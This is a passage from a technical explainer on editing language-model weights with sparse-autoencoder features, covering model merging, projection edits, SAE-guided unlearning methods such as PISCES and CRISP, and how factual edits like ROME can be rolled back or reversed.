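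The baselines may also have been weaker than necessary. Task arithmetic scored zero on code, which suggests that the four task vectors were added at too high a strength. Zhang and colleagues list no scaling factors for their baselines. In the earlier study of sixteen benchmarks, task arithmetic was the only method that worked reliably.

### SAE or random projection?

Zhang and colleagues ran the kind of control that Lei and colleagues omitted. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, they replaced the SAE with simpler ways of re-expressing the task vectors, keeping the layers and merging rule the same. They also kept the SAE and varied how they chose the layers.

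| What they varied | Version | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | SAE | 31.56 |
| Representation | Random projection | 31.01 |
| Representation | Principal components | 30.80 |
| Layer choice | Sensitivity ranking | 31.56 |
| Layer choice | Fisher importance | 29.90 |
| Layer choice | First layers | 28.27 |
| Layer choice | Random layers | 27.64 |

The SAE beat the random projection by 0.55 points. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the SAE version with the same main settings, it averaged 30.61, which is below the random projection's score. The standard deviation across those runs was 0.99, larger than the 0.55-point gap. These numbers don't support their conclusion that the benefit can't come merely from projecting the task vectors into another space.

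Choosing layers by sensitivity had a larger effect, scoring 3.9 points higher than choosing them at random. Most of the gain came from code, where sensitivity-based selection scored 36.6 and random selection scored 28.7. Comparing it with several random selections would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues don't show that any of their features is interpretable. They report that two tasks share 9.8% of their active SAE features, compared with 33.7% of the active entries in the raw task vectors, and take this as evidence that the SAE separates the tasks. But choosing 32 of the 384 features at random for each task would give an average overlap of 8.3%, so the low overlap follows almost entirely from allowing so few active features.

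Interpreting such a feature would also require a different approach. Researchers usually label an activation feature by reading the text that activates it, but a pattern of weight change has no such text. They would have to add the pattern to the model at different strengths and see which behaviours change. Without such an experiment, the method uses an interpretability tool but does not show what the feature represents.

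### Where to edit and what to add

Lei and colleagues use SAE features to decide where to edit, then add the raw task vector. Zhang and colleagues instead decide where to edit by measuring sensitivity, and use an SAE to build what they add.

Lei and colleagues advise against passing task vectors through an SAE, and Zhang and colleagues do exactly that, but they used different kinds of SAE. Lei and colleagues used directions learned from activations and apparently kept only a few of them, so most of the task vector was lost. Zhang and colleagues trained their SAE to reconstruct weight changes, and it captured about 85% of the variance. A dictionary learned from weights could therefore still work even if SAE directions from activations filter task vectors poorly. But a good result with the weight dictionary would not show that the features researchers label and study in activations are useful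 for merging.

The experiments also address different problems. Lei and colleagues' gains came from adding one task vector to its own base model, and their attempt to combine two task vectors failed. Zhang and colleagues merged three or four models but did not try using activation features to choose layers.

For an engineer, the choice of layers looks more promising than the choice of representation, because it mattered several times as much in the one set of experiments that tested both against random alternatives. The sensitivity ranking needs no SAE and takes minutes, so it is a natural baseline for the specificity score. If layers chosen by their features don't beat the same number of layers chosen by sensitivity, with α tuned on held-out problems for each, the engineer can merge the models without a feature dictionary.

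## How is a feature turned into a permanent change of the weights?

An engineer may want to remove one thing from a model, such as a private fact, and leave everything else alone. If an SAE feature tracks that thing, the engineer can switch the feature off at runtime. Editing a weight matrix can't reproduce this exactly, because removing a direction from the matrix's output removes it on every token.

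Researchers have tried several ways to make permanent edits more selective. The most successful reduce a language model's accuracy on a topic almost to the level of guessing, with little loss in its general knowledge scores. But a later comparison found substantial damage to knowledge of similar topics, and much of the removed knowledge came back after a little fine-tuning.

### Removing a direction from a matrix

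Suppose a layer computes x = W x_in, and d is a feature's direction, with length 1. The dot product dᵀx is the activation's reading along d. Subtracting that part of the activation gives

x′ = x − d(dᵀx) = (I − ddᵀ)x

where I is the identity matrix and ddᵀ is the square matrix with entries d_i d_j. Since x = W x_in, the engineer can get the same output by storing

W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W

This edit is called a projection. The new matrix's output has no component along d for any input, because dᵀW′ = dᵀW − (dᵀd)dᵀW = 0. If the layer adds a bias, the engineer has to project that too.

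In the toy layer from the first section, W has rows (0.8, 0.02) and (0.4, 0.16), and feature 3 has direction d = (0.6, 0.8). The projected matrix W′ has rows (0.32, −0.064) and (−0.24, 0.048). For the input (1, 10), W′ gives (−0.32, 0.24), the same result as switching feature 3 off at runtime. Unlike the filtered task vectors of Lei and colleagues, this edit comes from the feature's direction and needs no fine-tuned model. The edit also discards dᵀW, so nobody can recompute W from W′ and d alone.

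The projection always has the same effect as removing the whole component along d from this layer's output on every token at runtime. It isn't equivalent to removing d from the residual stream, because the embeddings and other layers may also write along d. To keep d out of the stream entirely, the engineer would have to apply the same projection to everything that writes to the stream.

The engineer can also edit the next layer by replacing its input matrix V with V(I − ddᵀ). *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (2025) derives an update of this type for video models. The edit is exact if V multiplies the activation directly. In most transformers, a normalization step first divides the activation by a measure of its length, which still includes the part along d, so the edit is not exact.

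### Why switching off a feature is different

Switching off feature 1 at runtime subtracts f₁(x)d₁ from x, where f₁(x) is the feature's strength. This strength is zero on most tokens, whereas the projection subtracts (d₁ᵀx)d₁ on every token.

Suppose d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is 2 × d₂ = (1.2, 1.6). The two scores are 1.2 and 2, so an SAE that keeps only the highest score marks only feature 2 as active. Switching off feature 1 at runtime changes nothing because it is already inactive. Projecting out d₁, however, leaves (0, 1.6), which lowers feature 2's score by 36%, from 2 to 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28.

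The share lost is the squared cosine between the two directions, here 0.6². In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, two random directions have an average squared cosine of 1/2304, so most unrelated features would lose about 0.04%. A feature whose cosine with the removed direction is 0.5 would lose a quarter. We should therefore expect a projection to mainly damage features whose directions are similar to the removed one, and these may well represent related topics.

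No other matrix can copy the runtime edit exactly. The activations (1.2, 1.6) and (0, 1) both leave feature 1 off, so an exact copy would leave both unchanged. But every vector in the plane is a combination of these two, so a linear map that preserves both preserves every vector and never removes feature 1. The same argument rules out an exact copy in a real layer whenever the inputs on which the feature is off span the layer's input space, which they nearly always will if the feature is rare. Testing the feature with a runtime edit therefore doesn't test the projection.

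An engineer could get around this by adding a neuron that fires when the feature does and writes −d, but this amounts to building part of the SAE into the model. Most researchers leave the architecture unchanged and rely on conditions already in the model. For example, a neuron's output weights matter only when the neuron fires, and a token's embedding matters mainly when that token appears.

### SALVE

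Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, edits the final layer of an image classifier by scaling its weights. If c_j is the jth entry of a feature's direction, the weight linking activation entry j to class i becomes

w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

where α sets the strength of the edit. A plus sign in place of the minus amplifies the feature. Weights on the entries that the feature uses most shrink the most. The factor is the same for every class and every image, so the edit contains no test of whether the feature is active.

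Flovik also defines a critical suppression threshold, the value of α at which an image's score for its correct class falls to zero, leaving out the bias. If no weight has yet reached zero, it is

α_crit ≈ Σ w_ij x_j / Σ |c_j| w_ij x_j

Suppose an image has activations 2 and 1, both weights are 1, and the feature's entries are 0.5 and 0.25. The score is 3, so the estimated threshold is 3/1.25 = 2.4. But the first weight reaches zero at α = 2 and can't go lower, so the score reaches zero only when the second weight does, at α = 4. Flovik therefore treats the formula as a lower bound and also computes the threshold numerically. A low threshold means the class depends heavily on one feature.

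In ResNet-18, a small image classifier, suppressing the main "church" feature cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left other classes mostly unaffected. The effect was stable across ten SAE training runs, and the results were similar in a vision transformer. However, runtime steering with the same features did about as well, as did an adapted version of ROME, an established weight-editing method. SALVE's advantage over steering is that the edit is permanent.

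Flovik did not test language models and leaves edits to deeper layers for future work. A classifier's last layer is unusually easy to edit because each output is a class, many classes have one dominant feature, and no later layer can restore what the edit removes.

### Editing the weights of selected neurons

In a language model, an MLP's output is a weighted sum,

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where a_i is the activation of neuron i and v_i is the vector of weights through which it writes. Changing v_i has no effect when a_i is zero. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so this condition is looser than the feature's own.

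In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) use this structure in a method called FeatureErase. They decode a feature into a pattern over neurons, pick the neurons with large entries, and set output weights to zero. Their formula zeroes a neuron's entire column of weights, although they describe the edit as finer than deleting whole neurons. If the code does the same, the method differs from ordinary neuron deletion only in which neurons it picks.

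They fine-tuned Gemma 2 on 1,500 invented private facts and then tried to remove them. All values are percentages.

| Model | Edit based on | Fails on private facts | Fails on rephrased questions | Answers unrelated questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Features | 81 | 77 | 60 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Neurons | 62 | 25 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Features | 70 | 67 | 65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons | 58 | 20 | 20 |

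The feature-based edit also changed perplexity only about a third as much as the neuron-based edit. It clearly beat the neuron-based edit, but that edit left the models unable to answer four-fifths of the unrelated questions. Even 60% may be a serious loss, depending on how many the models could answer before the edit. Chen and colleagues call their way of mapping features back to weights suboptimal.

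*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) introduces PISCES, which applies SAEs directly to the vectors v_i. The SAEs are trained on MLP outputs, which are sums of these vectors. PISCES finds features whose directions promote words related to the concept, and the researchers check these features by hand. It then edits only the neurons whose vectors contain such a feature strongly enough, relative to the strongest one.

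If three vectors contain the feature at strengths 4, 3 and 0.5, and the cutoff is half the maximum, PISCES edits the first two. It sets their strengths to a negative multiple of the maximum, such as −4, rather than to zero, so the neurons suppress the concept whenever they fire. Decoding each edited vector also adds the SAE's reconstruction error to the weights, which is one reason to edit few vectors.

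Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared PISCES with two fine-tuning methods. RMU moves activations on the target text towards a random direction, and ELM makes the model's predictions on the topic resemble those for a harmless alternative. The table gives each score for Gemma 2 2B as a percentage of the unedited model's score. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | Target concept (lower is better) | Similar topics | MMLU | Coherence |
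|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 |

The margins of error for the first two columns are 4 to 5 points, so PISCES and ELM removed about the same amount. PISCES did much less damage than ELM to similar topics, and somewhat less than RMU.

### Training the weights to suppress features

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, let training find the weight change. Their method selects features that fire more often and more strongly on the target text than on text about harmless related subjects. It then fine-tunes the model with LoRA, using a weighted sum of three losses:

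- the average strength of the selected features on the target text, plus a small term for overall feature activity;
- the change in the model's activations on the harmless text;
- the change in its final-layer activations on a few fluent sentences close to the topic.

The second loss penalizes any effect on text where the features should be inactive, so it serves the same purpose as the condition in the SAE's encoder. A single matrix can't represent that condition, but ordinary weight edits to several layers, with nonlinear steps between them, can approximate it.

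Ashuach and colleagues tested CRISP on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge, on which guessing gives 25% accuracy. They measured retention as accuracy on ordinary high-school and college biology.

| Model | Version | Target accuracy | Retention | MMLU | Fluency (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
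| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

CRISP removed about 85% of the accuracy above guessing in both models and reduced general knowledge only slightly, but the drop in Llama's fluency shows that text near the topic got worse. CRISP's advantage was smaller on cybersecurity questions, where Llama's accuracy fell from 41.0% to 29.4% and CRISP's overall score was only about 3 points higher than ELM's.

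The selected features also show the risk of choosing by label. An engineer searching the labels for biology would have missed two of those selected in Gemma. One, labelled as being about flowers, also fired on text about viral replication, and another, labelled as being about a financial crisis, also fired on text about poisoning and terrorism.

*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) describes a related method that uses SAE features to define a subspace of activation space relevant to the target. Training pushes activations on the target text out of that subspace and restricts the weight updates to it.

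### A later comparison

In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), Suslik, Shafran and Geva compared CRISP, PISCES and RMU on 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War. CRISP again brought Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on the target close to guessing, at 32.9%. But the model's accuracy on similar topics was 70.9% after CRISP, compared with 87.6% after a control that added noise to a few token embeddings. When the model wrote its answers, its accuracy on similar topics was 41.9% after CRISP and 78.4% after the control.

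This is far more damage than Ashuach and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that the two groups used different text to train CRISP. Ashuach and colleagues gave it harmless biology text to preserve and then tested the model on biology, whereas Suslik and colleagues gave it random sentences from Wikipedia. The training may protect only the neighbouring subjects that the engineer includes.

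The comparison also suggests that the edits are shallow. Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on a few paragraphs about the removed concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy with the earlier methods then rose to 70–76%. The model scored 76.9% when they only added noise to embeddings, so the fine-tuning undid most of the removal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reported that PISCES resisted relearning much better than its rivals, but they tested written answers, while these figures come from multiple-choice questions.

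Suslik and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the token embeddings, which the other methods don't change. They add EMBER, which breaks each embedding into a sum of shared directions plus an error term. It subtracts only the directions related to the concept and keeps the error term, so the edit adds no reconstruction error. It changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary per concept. Suslik and colleagues compute the shared directions by matrix factorization because they found SAEs unsuitable for embeddings.

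The EMBER experiments also included a control that most work on feature-based edits lacks, which changed the same embeddings in other ways. In Llama, EMBER alone cut accuracy on the target to 45.8%, compared with 69.6% from replacing the embeddings with their average and 76.9% with noise, so the choice of directions mattered. Combining EMBER with a similar edit to the MLPs cut target accuracy to 29.1%, while accuracy was 76.4% on similar topics and 60.4% on MMLU. After the same relearning test, target accuracy was 35%.

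### Methods that leave the weights alone

Some methods described as unlearning change only activations, so they can keep the encoder's condition exactly. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, force a feature to a fixed negative value whenever selected features fire. In Gemma 2 2B, their strongest version cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 58.6% to 27.2% and on four MMLU subjects from 57.1% to 53.5%. RMU cut WMDP-Bio accuracy to 31.5% with no loss on MMLU. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who holds the weights can remove the intervention.

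Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) argue in *Neuralyzing the Trace* that ordinary SAEs are poorly suited to narrow targets such as facts about one person. An SAE lowers its reconstruction error most by describing the largest parts of the activations. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three main directions of the background text carried 329 times as much energy as the three main directions that remained in the target text after the background directions were removed. An SAE may therefore blend the target into broader features.

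Their alternative, SCALPEL, is a contrastive SAE. Its training rewards similar feature patterns for rewritten versions of the same facts and penalizes similarity to text that the model should retain. They measured selectivity by dividing a feature's average strength on the target by its average strength on the background. The best features averaged 1.9 in an ordinary SAE and 24.5 in SCALPEL. Part of this gain is expected, because the training directly rewards the separation that the ratio measures.

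Zehavi and colleagues tested knowledge removal in three small models on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They plot the model's remaining usefulness against the probability it still gives to the removed answers, but give no single score for removal, retention or general ability. With ordinary SAE features, lowering that probability greatly reduced the model's usefulness. SCALPEL did far better and was competitive with RMU, which fine-tunes the weights. However, SCALPEL leaves the weights unchanged, and Zehavi and colleagues state that the stored knowledge remains. They name permanent edits guided by these features as the next step.

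### Detecting a concept without editing its feature

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a feature that is good for finding a concept can be bad for removing it. The paper studies diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Existing methods suppress an object by pushing its SAE features to negative values. With typical settings, this left between 45% and 100% of the altered activations with lengths outside the normal range, depending on the method.

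They instead used the features only to locate the object, then replaced the activation at each location with one from another part of the same image. The share of images that an AI model judged to have visible artifacts fell from 57.0% to 16.3% for one existing method and from 61.0% to 8.0% for another. It was 1–2% when they removed nothing. In a separate study, people preferred the replacement method in 885 of the 927 comparisons where they had a preference.

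Object removal changed less. For the method that started at 57.0% artifacts, the success rate fell from 87.2% to 85.4%. In the model with the largest fall in artifacts, neither approach removed objects more than 15% of the time, so some of its cleaner images still contain the object. The replacement also did not consistently protect against prompts designed to bring the object back.

PISCES is the strongest evidence that editing along features need not break a model. It edits a language model's weights along SAE features, also uses negative strengths, and still keeps nearly all of the model's coherence and MMLU scores. PISCES limits the damage by changing only selected neurons, whereas two of the image methods replace the whole activation with an altered reconstruction at every step. But coherence on general instructions is a lenient test because it might miss problems in text close to the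 removed concept, where CRISP's fluency fell.

CRISP is a weaker counterexample because it uses features mainly to specify what should change and leaves the form of the weight edit to training. This is closer to what Cassano and colleagues recommend. Their own replacement step isn't a permanent edit, since it has to run the SAE on every image and copy a suitable activation from elsewhere in that image. A language model has no obvious equivalent, because the activation at another word carries that word's meaning.

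## Why is changing weights riskier than reading activations, and what can be undone?

An engineer who misreads a feature can look again, because the model hasn't changed. If the engineer edits the weights because of that misreading, the mistake affects every later input, and getting the old model back usually takes a saved copy. Several research groups have tried to undo factual edits without a saved copy. These edits change a model's answer to a question such as who employs a certain person. The groups recovered the old answer in about half to more than 90% of cases. None of them tested pruned, rounded or merged weights, and there are reasons to expect worse results there.

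### What a mistake costs

A wrong interpretation of an activation misleads anyone who acts on it. For example, an engineer who trusted the label of CRISP's "flowers" feature might have ignored its activity on text about viral replication. Correcting this error only requires changing the label.

A runtime intervention changes the model's output, so switching off the wrong feature can ruin every answer while the intervention runs. The engineer can stop it at any time, but its effects may last until a new conversation starts. Language models usually reuse stored results from earlier tokens, and some of those results still reflect the altered activations. Stopping the intervention also doesn't correct answers that users have already received.

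A weight edit applies to every later input, including kinds of text that nobody tested. Anyone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses the edited model carries over any error in the edit, and an SAE trained on that model's activations learns the damaged model's features instead of the original's. Without a copy of the original model, an engineer also can't measure the damage with KL divergence, because the calculation requires both models.

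Changing weights is riskier than reading activations in that errors spread further and are harder to correct. A single wrong reading can still do more harm than a single weight edit, for example if a monitor misses a dangerous request.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Calling a weight edit irreversible can mean that the operation has no mathematical inverse. For example, after pruning sets a weight to zero, the old value can't be calculated from the zero. It can also mean that nobody kept the original weights, or that the edited model has already had consequences because other people have downloaded it, trained new models from it or acted on its answers.

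A saved checkpoint, meaning a complete copy of the weights, only preserves the original. It can't recall downloaded copies, and it doesn't give the operation an inverse, which matters when work on the model has continued. Suppose a team prunes a model in March, fine-tunes it until May, and discovers in June that the pruning removed something important. The old checkpoint contains the missing weights but none of the fine-tuning. The team could add the fine-tuning's weight changes to the old checkpoint, but those changes were learned with the pruned weights in place and may not suit the original ones.

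A rollback returns to the earlier model using a saved copy or a saved difference, and can restore exactly the same weights. A reversal recovers the earlier behaviour from the edited weights, without a saved copy. Because a reversal is another weight edit, it can have side effects of its own.

### What to save before each operation

The table lists the operations from earlier sections and what an engineer must save to restore the original weights.

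| Operation | Does it have an inverse? | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a stored update | Yes, subtraction, if the arithmetic is precise enough | The update, or the overwritten weights |
| Scaling | Yes, division, unless a factor is zero | The factors, and any weights scaled to zero |
| Projecting out a direction d | No | d and the vector dᵀW |
| Pruning | No | The deleted weights and their positions, plus the old values of any other weights the method adjusted |
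| Rounding | No | The original weights, or every rounding error |
| Merging | No, from the merged weights alone | The base model and each fine-tuned model or task vector |

SALVE, the image-classifier method, edits weights by multiplying them by scaling factors. Dividing by the same factors undoes a mild edit, but a strong edit reduces some factors to zero, which erases those weights.

Projection removes relatively little information from a matrix, and the edit can be undone if that information is saved. In the toy layer, projecting out d = (0.6, 0.8) removes dᵀW = (0.8, 0.14), which has one number for each of the layer's two inputs. Adding 0.6 times this vector to the first row of the new matrix and 0.8 times it to the second restores the old matrix. For a matrix that writes to Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the saved vector would have 1/2,304 as many entries as the matrix.

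Pruning and rounding discard much more. If pruning deletes half of Gemma 2 2B's 2.6 billion weights, restoring them requires 2.6 gigabytes for the values and about 0.3 gigabytes for their positions. Undoing SparseGPT generally requires a full copy of the original weights, which takes 5.2 gigabytes, because SparseGPT also adjusts the weights it keeps. If weights are rounded to multiples of 0.1, a stored 0.3 could have been anything from about 0.25 to 0.35.

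In the earlier merging example, the second weight rose by 0.1 because the maths model added 0.3 and the code model subtracted 0.2. Changes of 0.5 and −0.4 would have given the same sum, so an engineer can't work out each model's contribution from the merged weight alone. An engineer who has saved the maths task vector can subtract it from a plain sum to get the code model back. This fails with TIES, which produced (0.4, 0.3, 0.5). Subtracting the maths vector leaves (0, 0, 0.5), without the code model's −0.2, which TIES had dropped. The engineer would have to redo the merge without the maths model.

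### Why subtracting an update can fail

Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, the numbers it can represent are 1/128 apart, or about 0.008. Suppose a weight is 0.001 and an update adds 1. The exact sum is 1.001, but the computer rounds it to 1, the nearest available number. Subtracting the update then gives 0 instead of the original 0.001.

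Rounding can change the stored sum by up to about 0.4%. This error matters little if the update was small compared with the original weight, but if the update was much larger, the error can exceed the original weight, as it does here.

The simplest remedy is to save the overwritten weights. An engineer can also compute the difference between the new and old stored weights in 32-bit precision. In the example, this difference is about 0.999, whereas the intended update was 1. Subtracting this difference from the new weight in 32-bit precision recovers the old weight exactly, unless the old and new values differ in size by a factor of tens of thousands.

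### How factual edits work

The best evidence on collateral damage comes from factual editing, which doesn't use SAE features. A popular method, ROME, changes one matrix in one MLP. Cai and Cao (2024), in *O-Edit*, describe the idea behind it, which is to treat the matrix W as a memory that turns an input vector, the key, into an output vector, the value. To change what the model says about a subject, ROME finds the subject's key k* and trains a value v* that leads to the new answer. It then adds

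ΔW = (v* − W k*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

so that the new matrix turns k* into v*. Here C is an estimate, up to a constant factor, of the second-moment matrix S from the section on compression. Of all the changes that turn k* into v*, this one has the lowest perturbation energy,

ε² = ‖v* − W k*‖² / (k*ᵀS⁻¹k*)

if C is proportional to S. ROME therefore already minimizes the average disturbance to this layer's output, but the minimum can still be large. The energy grows with the size of the required change, and it is greater when the subject's key points in a direction that is common in ordinary text.

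The toy layer turns the key (1, 10) into (1, 2). Suppose we want an edit to change that output to (3, 2), and let C be the identity matrix for simplicity. ROME adds (2/101) × (1, 10) to the first row of the weight matrix. This also raises the first output for another key, (10, 1), by 2 × 20/101 = 0.40, from 8.02 to 8.42, although the edit was not meant to affect that key.

Overlap between keys also makes it hard to undo edits out of order. If a second edit raises the first output for (10, 1) from 8.42 to 9, it does so by adding 0.58. Subtracting the first edit later lowers this output to 8.60, below the intended 9. Even with perfect arithmetic and every update saved, an engineer who removes an old edit may have to redo the later ones.

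### Collateral damage

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) measured perplexity on Wikipedia text after edits with ROME and with its successor MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers and can edit many facts at once. The replacement facts came from CounterFact, a dataset of false statements about real subjects.

| Model | Original perplexity | After one ROME edit (average) | After 1,000 MEMIT edits at once |
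|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 17.80 | 44.51 | 17.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.46 | 9.59 | 10.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.43 | 8.07 | 7.66 |

On average, one ROME edit damaged GPT-2 XL far more than a thousand MEMIT edits did, but a few very damaging edits may account for much of that average. One edit raised perplexity to more than 21 million, and four others raised it to between 748 and 1,196. The average can't include the 21 million edit, because that edit alone would have added more than 4,600 to it even if spread over all 4,700 facts in the study. Holmov and colleagues report no median, so a typical edit could do much less damage than the table suggests.

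ROME damaged the newer models less, though Qwen's perplexity still rose by 9%. MEMIT edits raised Llama's perplexity by 14%. We don't know how much of this difference comes from the models' size, their training or the editing software's settings.

Repeated ROME edits cause a steadier decline. Cai and Cao applied them one after another to Mistral 7B. After 200 edits, the model scored 0.72 for giving the new answers and 0.31 for leaving unrelated answers alone. After 1,000 edits, the scores had fallen to 0.28 and 0.06, and the edits had ruined most unrelated answers and most of the earlier edits. Cai and Cao propose making each update orthogonal to earlier ones. AlphaEdit, another editing method, similarly restricts its changes to directions that matter little for the knowledge it should preserve.

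These results show that editing one matrix to change one fact can occasionally make a whole model unusable. An engineer who checked only whether the model had learned the new fact would miss the damage. The results come from research models with at most 8 billion weights, and they don't give a damage rate for feature-guided edits.

### Keeping edits out of the weights

An edit is simple to undo if it stays separate from the original weights. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a method called SoLA, which trains a small LoRA module for each edit, freezes it, and stores it with a key taken from the model's activations at the last token of the input. For each new input, SoLA finds the nearest stored key. If the distance is below 0.01, the matching module adds its output to the computation. Otherwise, the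 original model runs unchanged.

The engineer undoes an edit by deleting its key. Luo and colleagues demonstrate this with five questions. The original model placed the star Nu Cancri in Hydra, the edited model correctly placed it in Cancer, and after they deleted the key, the model answered Hydra again. Deleting four of the five keys restored the four old answers, and the fifth edit still worked.

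Five examples are too few to establish a success rate, but SoLA's design makes success likely because it never changes the base weights. SoLA could fail if another stored key lies within 0.01 of the same input, since the wrong module might then be used. A test with thousands of similar edits would show how often this happens.

Luo and colleagues describe SoLA's rollback as the first of its kind, but GRACE, an older method they compare it with, also stores its edits separately, so deleting an entry there should have a similar effect. Both methods resemble runtime interventions more than weight edits. They run an extra component on every input and need more storage with each edit, so they don't help an engineer who wants a smaller model.

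A feature-guided edit can still be kept separate from the base model's weights. CRISP, for example, uses features to train a LoRA update. If the engineer keeps that update in its own file and loads it alongside the base model, removing the file undoes the edit exactly. Adding the update permanently to the weights makes the model slightly simpler to run, but the engineer then needs a saved copy of the original weights to undo the edit exactly.

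### Recovering old answers without the old weights

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, assume that someone has only the edited model and doesn't know which fact has changed. Their method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple components ordered by size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component, like a ROME update, is a column vector times a row vector. If the update is larger than any component of the original matrix, the largest component of the edited matrix will be nearly the same as the update. Youssef and colleagues therefore delete the k largest components and keep the rest.

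Suppose the original matrix has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and an edit adds 10 to the 2. Deleting the largest component of the result removes the 12, which contains both the edit and the original 2. If the edit had instead added 0.5 to the 1, deleting the largest component would remove the original 2 and leave the edit in place. The method depends on the edit being large, and it always removes some of the original matrix too.

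They tested 310 ROME edits on each of four models. The reversal succeeded if the model's next token matched the original model's.

| Model | Success with k = 1 | Best k | Success with best k | Edited answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J 6B | 32.3% | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

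The largest component had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the ROME update in GPT-2 XL, but only 0.20 in Llama. This explains why deleting one component was enough to reverse the edit in most GPT-2 XL cases but hardly ever in Llama. When reversal failed, the model sometimes gave an answer that was neither the original nor the edited one. In other cases the edit survived. Qwen, for example, still named Nissan as the creator of the BMW 5 Series.

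Youssef and colleagues found the best k by comparing outputs with those of the original model, which someone without that model can't do. This matters little for ROME, because the success rate changes only slightly above k = 10. For AlphaEdit, the best k was 475 in GPT-2 XL, with a success rate of 81%, and 2,162 in Llama, with 64%. GPT-2 XL's edited matrices have at most 1,600 components each, so the method had to discard the largest 30% of them. MEMIT edits were also harder to reverse. The best success rates for single edits were 55% in Qwen and 75% in Mistral 7B, and after a batch of 1,000 edits they were 47% and 67%.

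### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues looked for a fixed set of weights whose removal would undo any ROME edit to a given model. They made 3,000 separate edits and trained one mask, a grid of ones and zeros, that sets the same weights in the edited matrix to zero for every edit. The training loss is lower when the model gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one. It also penalizes differences from the original model's predictions and the removal of more than 10% of the matrix.

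In GPT-2 XL, a mask that deleted 10% of the edited layer's weights reversed 83% of the edits used to train it and 82% of 1,700 held-out edits. The table shows results for held-out edits. An edit counts as reversed if the model gives the old answer a higher probability than the edited one.

| Editing method | Model | Weights deleted from the layer | Edits reversed | Same top token as the original model | Perplexity after masking |
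|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 25.68 |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 10.14 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.76 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 19.00 |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 12.53 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.74 |

The reversal measure is lenient because a model passes if it gives the old answer a probability of 2% and the edited one 1%, even if it would output something else. Top-token agreement is stricter and closer to Youssef and colleagues' measure. By top-token agreement, the mask restored 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, compared with 94.5% for deleting components, which needs no training. In Qwen, the two methods were about equal. The comparison is rough because the studies used different sets of facts, but it gives no sign that the trained mask works better.

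As a side effect, the mask raised perplexity in four of the six combinations. In Llama with MEMIT edits, perplexity rose from 10.78 to 12.53, so undoing the edits harmed general prediction more than making them had. The mask did repair much of the damage that ROME had done to GPT-2 XL, reducing the worst perplexity from more than 21 million to 55.

The mask has limited practical use because training it requires the original model's outputs, and anyone who still has the original could copy the old matrix back. The mask might help if a distributor trained it in advance and shared it with users, who could apply it to suspicious copies. It could also make a model harder to edit. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active during ROME editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%.

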